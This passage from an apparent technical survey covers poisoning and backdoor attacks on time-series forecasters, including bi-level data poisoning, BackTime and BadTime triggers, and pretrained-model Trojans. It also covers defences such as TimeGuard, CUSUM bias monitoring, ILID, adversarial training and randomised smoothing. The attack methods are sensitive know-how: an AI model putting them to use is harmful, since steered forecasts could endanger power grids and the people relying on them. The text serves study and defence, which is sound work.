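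Suppose the company earned €10 million in each of the last four quarters, and the buyer's model multiplies each quarter's profit by a constant θ to predict the next. With the true figures, θ is 1 and the forecast for next year is €40 million. If the owner shifts profits so that the quarters show 8, 9, 11 and 12, the total is the same but the best fit is

θ = ( 9 × 8 + 11 × 9 + 12 × 11 ) / ( 8² + 9² + 11² ) ≈ 1.14

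The forecast for next year rises to about €67 million. Part of the increase comes from starting at 12 instead of 10, but the model would also predict growth from an accurate figure. Given 10 for one quarter, it forecasts 11.4 for the next. Four quarters are far too few for a serious model, and a longer history would be harder to bias.

To fit a model of order 2, the buyer turns the series into a table where each row has one quarter's profit as the answer and the previous two quarters' profits as inputs. The third quarter's profit is the answer in one row and an input in two others. Earlier attacks on regression changed either the inputs or the answers, so they did not cover this case, where changing one profit changes both.

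The attacker chooses the parameters θ_target of a model that would give the desired forecasts, and solves

minimise ½ ‖ θ*(δ) − θ_target ‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ C

where θ*(δ) is the model that the buyer would fit to the altered series. This is a bi-level problem, because testing each perturbation requires fitting the model again. The attacker uses projected gradient descent, and the chain rule splits the gradient's main ingredient into two parts:

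effect of δ on θ = ( effect of the table on θ ) × ( effect of δ on the table )

The first part comes from the squared error having zero slope at the best fit. When the table changes, θ must move just enough to keep that slope at zero. The second part is a matrix of zeros and ones that records where each value appears in the table. If the buyer also centres or rescales the data, the attacker multiplies by one more part, so a cleaning step the attacker knows about doesn't prevent the attack.

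Alfeld and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial series of 100 daily values, with models of order 7 and 150 target models for each series. The largest budget, C = 2, would allow a change of 0.2 to every value, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the random daily changes. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 2 reduced the attacker's average loss from 0.393 to 0.294 for the nearest targets and from 0.722 to 0.580 for the farthest.

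They also report that the smallest budget moved the model by an average of 0.911 towards targets 1.294 away. They seem to have calculated this by subtracting the loss from 1.294, although they define the loss as half the squared distance. Converting the loss to a distance gives a shift of about 0.4. Even that is hard to believe, because the first 0.25 of budget would have cut the loss by 0.44 and the next 0.25 by only 0.02. Without a measured loss for a budget of zero, the results show that larger changes steer the model farther, but not how much a small change achieves. The loss also measures distance between parameters rather than between forecasts.

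### BackTime: a trigger in the traffic data

An operator can detect a permanent bias from its error records. A backdoor is harder to catch this way because the model forecasts normally until a short pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed what they believe is the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several series together. GridTroj, the attack on local electricity networks, later built on the same idea.

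An attacker usually changes labels to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. A forecaster's labels are later values in the same series, so BackTime writes both the trigger and the target pattern into the history. At each chosen moment, it overwrites four readings with a trigger and the next seven with the target pattern. A model trained to predict 12 readings from the previous 12 learns that this pattern follows the trigger. Once the model is in use, the attacker writes a trigger into the four latest readings to make it forecast the target pattern.

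To choose which moments to alter, Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary model, sorted the moments by its forecast error and divided them into ten groups. They then planted a simple backdoor in each group in turn. The backdoor worked best in the groups with the largest errors, so BackTime uses the 3% of moments where the ordinary model's error is largest. The attacker can choose any variables to alter, and the main tests altered 30% of them, or about 107 of the 358 road sensors in one dataset.

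A small neural network generates each trigger from the six readings before it and from similarities between the chosen series. It can't use later readings, because an attacker tampering with live data wouldn't have them yet. The attacker trains this network alongside a surrogate forecaster, which learns from the poisoned data. The network then adjusts its triggers to bring the surrogate's forecasts closer to the target pattern.

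To make triggers hard to see, BackTime passes the network's raw output g through a function that always lies between −1 and 1:

trigger = 0.2 × standard deviation × tanh( g )

A penalty also pushes the values in each trigger to sum to zero, so that they fluctuate like ordinary noise. The limit for the target pattern is 0.4 standard deviations.

The poisoned readings can differ from the real ones by more than these limits, because BackTime adds both patterns to the last reading before the trigger, not to the readings it replaces. For example, if traffic rises from 1,000 vehicles to 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400, even a very small trigger replaces the last four readings with values near 1,000. Large changes like this may be common, since BackTime picks moments that are hard to forecast.

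The 3% figure also understates how much of the data changes. The attack alters 11 readings for each chosen moment, so if the altered stretches don't overlap, they cover about a third of the chosen series and 10% of the whole dataset. The true shares are probably lower because hard moments tend to come close together. The attack still worked when the researchers halved the rate to 1.5% of moments.

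The table gives mean absolute errors averaged over three forecasters. "Random" is a simpler attack that repeats one random trigger at random moments.

| Dataset | Clean-input error, no attack | Clean-input error, BackTime | Distance from target, no attack | Distance from target, random | Distance from target, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
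| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| Transformer readings (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

BackTime reduced the distance from the target by 44% to 84%. On four of the five datasets, the random trigger achieved at least three quarters of BackTime's reduction. This suggests that much of the effect comes from writing the target pattern into the history many times. The designed trigger mattered more for some forecasters. On the first traffic dataset, the random trigger had no effect on TimesNet, while BackTime reduced the model's distance from the target from 28.6 to 20.8.

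Accuracy on clean inputs changed little on most datasets. On the weather data, the error fell by a third, and there is no obvious reason why poisoning would improve a model that much. The results may vary a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence of a real effect.

Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors on the poisoned data. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In later tests for *BadTime*, the same detectors did better against BackTime, averaging between 0.60 and 0.80 on three sets of electrical transformer readings. But when set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean data, they caught at most about 13% of the poisoned data on average.

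### Longer forecasts and pretrained models

BackTime's target pattern starts right after the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) presents a successor that lets the attacker place the pattern at chosen positions within the forecast. An attacker could use this to create a false peak at a particular hour.

*BadTime* extends the method from 12 steps to as many as 720. Its attack splits the trigger among several variables and places each piece at the delay where that variable best predicts the target. It also poisons both moments that already resemble the target pattern and moments that look very different from it, because if it poisoned only one kind, the model could associate the pattern with those circumstances instead of with the trigger.

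Across 42 combinations of dataset and forecaster, the average distance between 96-step forecasts and the attacker's target was about 0.72 without an attack, 0.67 with BackTime and 0.29 with BadTime. BadTime raised the average error on clean inputs by only 0.7%. BadTime has an advantage in this comparison because its attacker runs the whole training process, as a company that trains models for customers might, while BackTime's attacker controls only the data.

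Pretrained forecasters can be vulnerable after release if operators keep fine-tuning them on new data. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, 2025) describes this threat for models that forecast satellite measurements. A project funded by the European Space Agency ran a public competition on it, in which teams had to reconstruct 45 triggers from 45 poisoned models. More than 200 teams took part, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026).

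A trigger planted in a pretrained model before release could reach many more users, but only if it survived their fine-tuning. An earlier attack, BackTransfer, carried triggers from pretrained time-series classifiers into models that users adapted from them. No similar test appears to have been published for a public forecasting model. Chen and colleagues, who developed GridTroj, left forecasters based on language models out of their study.

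Weather services might also train a model together through federated learning. Each service trains on its own data and sends only its parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. If the server averages the changes from 20 services equally, one service that misreports its change to a parameter by 10 can shift that parameter in the shared model by 0.5. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Chichifoi and colleagues in which poisoning a few participants distorted temperature forecasts across large regions.

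### Removing the backdoor

Most defences against backdoors come from research on classifiers. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 of them to forecasting and found that most gave little protection. Some look for suspicious training windows, but an attack on 30% of the variables leaves most of each window normal. Others assume that a model learns poisoned examples unusually fast, but in forecasting, the errors on clean and poisoned windows became similar within a few rounds of training, partly because neighbouring windows contain pieces of the same pattern. Detectors that check live inputs did barely better than guessing and made forecasting about 4 to 100 times slower.

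TimeGuard, their own defence, judges each variable separately. It starts training on a small set of windows that pass two tests. The first uses a model that reconstructs the past from the future. A backdoor teaches a model to predict the target pattern from the trigger, but not the trigger from the target pattern, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. The second test rejects windows that closely resemble many others, because an attacker has to repeat similar patterns for the model to learn them. TimeGuard then gradually adds more windows until it uses half of the data.

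The table compares how well it and PDB, the best of the older defences, protect against BackTime. A larger distance from the target means the attack steered the forecast less.

| Defence | Traffic, clean error | Traffic, distance from target | Transformers, clean error | Transformers, distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 | 1.27 | 1.42 |
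| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | 1.27 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard did much better than PDB on the traffic data but about the same on the transformer readings, where both raised the clean error by 14%. Unlike PDB, it doesn't need data already verified as clean. It also worked on a forecaster based on a language model, increasing the distance between the forecasts and the attacker's target at least fivefold. These scores don't measure forecast accuracy when a trigger is present, so a defended model could avoid the target and still be badly wrong.

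Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about TimeGuard and designed triggers to pass both tests. On the traffic data, the distance from the target was then 30.6 with the defence and 15.3 without it. The new triggers weakened the defence but also made the attack slightly less effective on an undefended model.

TimeGuard works only if the defender controls the training. A customer who receives a finished model can fine-tune it on clean data instead. Against BadTime, fine-tuning with 5% as much data as the original training used removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect, depending on the dataset. Using 50% removed 86% to 95%, but that would repeat much of the training the customer had paid someone else to do. The error on clean inputs stayed close to normal whether or not the backdoor was gone, so the customer couldn't use an ordinary accuracy test to check whether the fine-tuning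 had worked.

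## Detecting and resisting a steered forecast

An accuracy test on clean data can miss a hidden trigger, but once the model is in use, each forecast can soon be checked against the true value. An operator who records every error with its sign can test whether the average error has shifted. The test requires no knowledge of the model or the attack, and it works the same way whether someone altered the inputs or the training data.

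### How long a steady bias can hide

Return to the demand model whose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and suppose an attacker adds 50 MW to every forecast. The number of independent forecasts the operator needs is

n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × 100 / 50 )² ≈ 31.4

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, counting biases in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. The operator therefore needs about 32 forecasts. If the operator has to estimate the model's normal bias from an earlier period of the same length, each period needs 63 forecasts.

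An attacker who alters only one forecast in ten lowers the average bias to 5 MW. Dividing the bias by ten multiplies n by a hundred, to about 3,100. Collecting that many hourly forecasts takes more than four months instead of a day and a half.

Both waits are longer in practice, because a forecast that is too high at 3 p.m. is usually too high at 4 p.m. If the correlation between one hour's error and the next is 0.8 and fades steadily over longer gaps, each forecast provides only a ninth as much information as it would if the errors were independent. The operator then needs about 12 days to find the constant bias and more than three years to find the occasional one.

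Sorting forecast errors into groups can reveal an attack sooner. If the attacker raises only the 6 p.m. forecast, the average over all hours moves by about 2 MW, and the operator would need roughly two years of independent errors to notice. Testing each hour of the day separately takes about 62 days, even with the 24 tests made strict enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Sorting also helps against an attacker who copies the timing rule of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues and strikes when the prediction interval is among the widest tenth. An operator who tests only the forecasts with those wide intervals needs to wait for about 320 forecasts in total, instead of 3,100, or somewhat more than 320 if errors are larger at such times.

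### Running checks

Repeating a 5% test after every forecast will soon produce a false alarm, so operators need a check designed to run continuously. The simplest is the tracking signal, which is the running sum of errors divided by their average absolute size. For the demand model, the usual limit of 4 corresponds to a sum of about 319 MW. But a running sum of unbiased errors can also move far from zero. After ten forecasts its standard deviation is 316 MW, so the signal would be outside the limits about 31% of the time with no attack. Operators can restart the sum regularly or give old errors less weight.

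The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, deals with this by subtracting an allowance k from each error and never letting the sum fall below zero:

C_t = max( 0, C_(t−1) + e_t − k )

With k at 25 MW, errors of +60, −10, +130 and +40 give sums of 35, 0, 105 and 120. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a limit h, and a second sum with the signs reversed detects forecasts that are too low. Operators usually set k to half the bias they want to catch. The table uses a standard approximation for independent errors, with k at 25 MW and h at 800 MW.

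| Bias in the forecasts | Average number of forecasts before an alarm |
|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | about 370 |
| 50 MW on one forecast in ten | a little over 300 |
| 20 MW on every forecast | about 115 |
| 50 MW on every forecast | about 29 |
| 100 MW on every forecast | about 11 |

The test detects the constant 50 MW bias quickly but hardly distinguishes the occasional attack from no attack. An attacker who knew the allowance could also keep the bias just below it, as in the 20 MW row, and stop before an alarm became likely.

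None of this helps against an attacker who needs to alter only one forecast. A saboteur who lowers the forecast for a single winter evening does the damage before the error is known. Even afterwards, the error may not prove tampering, because about one in twenty ordinary forecasts misses by more than 200 MW.

### Are steered forecasts harder to spot?

Govindarajulu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that steered forecasts are "closer and hence undetectable" compared with merely degraded ones, but a smaller difference can still be easy to detect. Their figures are consistent with samples of about 250 errors each, for which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic above roughly 0.12 is significant at the 5% level. All their directional attacks exceeded that threshold, and the only attacks that did not were ones that capped the forecast.

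The comparison also held the size of the input change equal, not the size of the forecast change. A capped forecast often barely moves, so its errors look normal. Suppose instead that two attackers each shift every forecast by 50 MW, one always upwards and the other in a random direction. If the original errors are symmetric around zero, the sizes of the errors have the same distribution after either attack. The upward attack also leaves a nonzero mean error, so it is easier to detect.

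### Checks on the inputs

Checking the inputs can stop an attack before anyone acts on the forecast. Weather services already check whether each reading is consistent with its neighbours in time and space and falls within a reasonable range of the best estimate. Imgrund and colleagues point out that these checks are meant to catch natural errors, and a careful attacker can pass them.

A second source is more useful against a steady offset. Suppose an operator has two temperature feeds, each with independent errors of about 1 degree, so the difference between them typically varies by 1.4 degrees. If an attacker adds 2 degrees to one feed, the difference in a single hour looks ordinary. But the average difference over 24 hours should vary by only about 0.3 degrees, and the offset is seven times that. If the attacker instead adds 2 degrees in half the hours and subtracts 2 in the other half,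 the average difference doesn't change, but the average squared difference triples. Real weather errors persist from hour to hour, so the test would be weaker in practice. The test fails completely if both suppliers resell the same underlying forecast, which an operator may not know.

The most recent readings deserve the strictest checks, since Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained forecasters respond most to those. The frequency check that Govindarajulu and colleagues proposed would miss a constant offset, which adds no rapid fluctuation and is the change best suited to a lasting bias.

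### What a 3% detection rate means

The attack on GenCast gave the most pessimistic result for input checks. Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often a statistical test would detect the smallest perturbation that produced an extreme forecast. The rate was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. The same test detected the older AdvDM attack more than 99.9% of the time, and DP-Attacker about 95% of the time for wind and rain and 46% for temperature. Those attacks were easier to detect because they needed much more noise.

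The paper calls this a best case for the defender, who knows the normal error variance exactly. That variance never changes, and the background error accounts for all the natural noise. The defender uses a chi-square test to check whether the total variance is higher than it should be. A real weather service knows its errors far less precisely, so this test would do worse in practice.

However, it is a best case only for tests of total variance. With 65,160 independent grid points, the measured standard deviation of the errors varies by about 0.28% by chance, while the average wind attack raises it by only about 0.08%, so the test was bound to have difficulty detecting the attack. A defender who knew the attacker's pattern could do far better. An increase of 0.08% corresponds to changes of about 4% of the normal error at each point. If the defender multiplied every error by the sign of the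 pattern at that point and added the results, the attack would contribute about 2,600 times the normal error at one point, and chance only about 255 times.

The defender doesn't know the pattern. But GenCast is public, so a weather service that saw a surprising storm in its forecast could calculate which input changes would best produce that storm, then check its input data for them. Real errors at neighbouring points are correlated, which would make this test less sensitive, and if the attack hid a storm instead, the defender would have no obvious place to look. No one appears to have published an attempt at this for a weather model. For now, the 3% figure is good evidence that a simple variance check will fail, but much weaker evidence that detection in general will.

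### Learned detectors

Another option is to train a detector, or to use the forecaster itself as one. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested a detector that examines an input's position relative to its neighbours in a neural network's internal representation. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.60 against the ordinary attacks and from 0.02 to 0.27 against INTARG. If a tenth of the inputs are false, flagging every input scores 0.18, so some of the INTARG results would be no better than that.

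*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents ILID, a detector for pretrained forecasters, which accept inputs of any length. ILID splits the input window into shorter series, such as the odd- and even-numbered readings, and makes a forecast from each. Genuine data should give similar forecasts. A perturbation designed for the full window should lose its effect when half the readings are missing, so the forecasts should disagree. The operator sets the detection threshold using only clean data, by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, a detector checking hourly forecasts would raise about 88 false alarms a year.

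The researchers tested ILID on TimeGPT, TimesFM and Time-LLM with three energy datasets. They reported strong detection both when the attacker knew the model and when the attacker could only query it. ILID doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so it is practical for a customer of a commercial service.

ILID is probably weakest against a steady bias. If an attacker adds 50 MW to every reading, the odd and even readings are both 50 MW too high, and the two forecasts rise together. The main version of ILID compares the forecasts by their correlation, which ignores any constant difference between them. Other similarity measures, which Ma and colleagues found to work about as well, would also show the two forecasts agreeing. ILID should therefore catch intricate perturbations better than simple ones.

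Purification, in which a generative model trained on normal data cleans each input before the main model uses it, has a similar limit. *NADD* (2026), which develops the method for image classifiers, presents it as a way to deal with new attacks without retraining. But a temperature series that is uniformly 1 degree too warm is still normal, so the generative model is unlikely to change it.

### Training on attacked data

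Adversarial training tries to make the forecaster itself less sensitive. In each round of training, the developer attacks the current model, then adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the error on the altered inputs:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

A model with one input shows why training against an attacker makes forecasts less accurate on clean data. Suppose demand rises by 30 MW for each degree above normal, temperatures vary by about 5 degrees, and other causes add an error of 50 MW. Ordinary training finds the correct weight of 30, and an attacker who can change the temperature by 2 degrees can move the forecast by 60 MW. Training against that attacker lowers the weight to about 26. The attacker can then move the forecast by only 52 MW, but the error on clean data rises from 50 to about 54 MW because the model responds too little to real temperature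 changes.

The trade-off looks poor in this case, as it did for the single wind farms, whereas the German map model lost a modest amount of everyday accuracy and had much less error under attack. Training also takes much longer. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 attack steps in each round, each requiring its own gradient, so their method needs roughly a hundred times as much computation as ordinary training. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to require too much computation for leading weather models, or to make them less accurate than the physics-based forecasts they replaced.

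Developers usually train against untargeted attacks. In a linear model, this training must also protect against steering, because the same largest shift, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, limits every attacker, so smaller weights help against all of them. This protection isn't guaranteed in a neural network, because the developer finds only an approximate maximum in each round, and the model may learn to resist only one search method. *NADD* describes poor performance against unseen attacks as a general weakness of adversarial training in classifiers.

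The wind study gives the most direct evidence that training only on untargeted attacks mostly protects a model against steering too. Judging by the average deformation scores, exact-target attacks on the map model closed most of the distance to their targets before this training and roughly 10% to 15% after it. However, attacks aiming for forecasts between 25% and 50% of capacity still closed nearly 40% of the distance. A developer who cares about steering should at least test attacks in both directions and toward a few plausible ranges, and could include these attacks in the training.

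### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, makes a forecast from each noisy copy and combines the results. A perturbation that depends on exact values should lose much of its effect. Smoothing is attractive because it comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any perturbation up to a certain size, whether the attack is directional, bounded or exact-target.

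Liu and colleagues, in their 2022 study of attacks through related series, proved a guarantee for probabilistic forecasts. If G(r) is the smoothed model's probability that the outcome stays below a set of limits r, a perturbation δ can change it by at most

√d × ‖δ‖ / σ

where d is the number of series, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This is the right kind of promise for an operator who worries about the stated chance of a shortage, but the numbers are weak. With ten series and noise of 100 MW, changing a single reading by 10 MW could move a probability by up to 32 percentage points. A general property of normally distributed noise gives a much tighter limit of about 4 points for the same change, however many series there are. Changing 24 readings by 10 MW each raises that limit to 19 points.

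Part of smoothing's guarantee comes from making the forecast less precise. In a linear model, the added noise averages out, so smoothing doesn't change the mean forecast or make it harder to shift. It only widens the distribution around the mean, so a given shift changes any stated probability less.

A newer guarantee applies to the forecast value itself. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, ask how large a perturbation must be before the smoothed prediction can move by more than a tolerance τ. If C is the variance of the forecasts from the noisy copies, the prediction is safe up to a radius of

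R = σ × √( ln( 1 + τ² / C ) )

Suppose the noise is 50 MW, the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 40 MW, and the operator will tolerate a shift of 20 MW. Then R is 23.6 MW. Zhang and Frank's main contribution is to use the slope of the smoothed forecast as well. If ‖G‖ is the size of that slope, the largest possible shift for a perturbation of size R is

√( C − σ²‖G‖² ) × √( exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ² ) + R‖G‖

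With a gentle slope of 0.2, the safe radius in the example grows to about 33.5 MW. That covers a change of 33.5 MW to one reading, but only 2.6 MW to each of the 168 readings in a window, and a steady offset changes them all. Zhang and Frank tested the method on predicting how far images of handwritten digits had been rotated, so its value for forecasting has so far only been calculated, not tested.

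Smoothing also takes time. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness, because both the prediction and the guarantee require many samples. The delay hardly matters for a small demand model that runs once an hour, but it might matter for a weather model that takes minutes per forecast.

### How the defences did on related series

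Liu and colleagues compared smoothing with two alternatives. One trains the model on noisy data. The other, which they call mini-max, is a form of adversarial training in which a second network learns to attack a few series at random while the forecaster learns to withstand the attacks. The table shows the weighted quantile loss, where lower is better.

| Data, attack and number of series altered | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
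|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, no attack | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, deterministic, 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| Electricity, deterministic, 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, probabilistic, 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, probabilistic, 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
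| Traffic, deterministic, 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |

Smoothing was sometimes no better than no defence, and it was worse against the probabilistic attack on one electricity series. It did about as well as noisy training throughout. Since the smoothed model was also trained on noisy data, the averaging step seems to have added very little. Mini-max was the best defence against large attacks, and it almost cancelled the attack's effect on the traffic data.

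Oddly, every defence improved accuracy on clean data, the opposite of what happened with wind power. The undefended model had probably fitted its training data too closely, a problem that adding noise often reduces. So some of the apparent protection is a general gain in accuracy. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because it assumes noise of a fixed size, while the researchers scaled the noise to each reading. The table measures forecast error, so it doesn't show whether a defended forecast still moved in the attacker's chosen direction.

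### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. Among the recent proposals, Ma and colleagues considered this for ILID. They report that choosing the readings in each subsample at random defeats adaptive attacks, because the attacker can't prepare for a particular split. However, an attacker using the steady offset would not need to know the split.

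TimeGuard, the 2026 defence against hidden triggers, was also tested against an adaptive attacker and kept much of its effect. On clean traffic data it raised the error modestly, by 1.8% on average and by 6.5% for one of the three forecasters, according to the results in *TimeGuard*, although the accompanying text puts the loss at no more than 3.5%. In the wind study, the attacker used the retrained model's own parameters, which is a fair but not exhaustive test of adversarial training. The guarantee from Zhang and Frank holds within its radius without such a test, apart from a small chance that the sampled estimates behind it are wrong.

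There is little other evidence on how to defend pretrained forecasters. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six models but no defences, and left adversarial training, detection and guarantees to future work. They found that larger models were usually easier to attack with gradients, although the smaller version of TimesFM was more vulnerable than the larger one. Size made no consistent difference to attacks that used only queries. These results are too mixed to recommend a smaller model on security grounds.

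### Measures outside the model

Some of the cheapest protection does not involve machine learning. A meter can attach a digital signature to each reading, a code computed from the reading and a secret key, so that the operator can tell if anyone changed the value in transit. This would protect against tampering with a data link, but it would not have stopped InterGen, whose false estimates would have carried a valid signature, and it would not stop someone from warming a thermometer by hand.

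Operators can also store each reading once, when it arrives, and make every forecast from the stored copy. This prevents the many published attacks that depend on giving the same reading a different false value in each input window. Su and colleagues found that such attacks were far weaker when limited to one false value per reading.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend that military and space users rely only on trusted data sources, even though this may make forecasts less accurate. A power company could instead keep the doubtful sources and limit their influence by taking the median of several models' forecasts. Suppose three models forecast 990, 1,000 and 1,010 MW, and an attacker raises the middle forecast by 500 MW. The average rises by 167 MW, but the median rises only to 1,010 MW. If an attacker alters only one of three forecasts, the median always stays within the range of the other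 two. This protection disappears if all three models use the same false temperature, so using different data matters more than using different model designs. Heinrich and colleagues suggest a similar approach for wind power, which is to add up forecasts for individual farms, which were hard to steer, instead of using one weather map for the whole country. Nobody yet knows whether this would be as accurate.

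Disagreement between models is also a sensible trigger for human review. A person can telephone a power station, or ask why one supplier forecasts a warm evening and another doesn't. People are much less likely to question a forecast that is 50 MW too high every day but still within the usual range, so human review is better suited to catching single large errors, with the statistical checks used for small, steady ones.

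Reserves have to cover the errors that get past these defenses. The operator in the earlier example held 164 MW above the forecast to keep the chance of a shortage at 5%. If that operator believed an attacker had lowered one forecast in ten by 50 MW, without knowing which, holding about 172 MW would keep the chance at 5%. Assuming that every forecast was 50 MW too low would require 214 MW. The extra 8 MW costs little, and it should protect against the most damaging kind of error, which for demand is a forecast that is too low. Reserves alone are not enough, since the attack on Swiss demand moved some forecasts by more than 1,000 MW. They become affordable only once checks on the inputs have limited how far an attacker can move the forecast.
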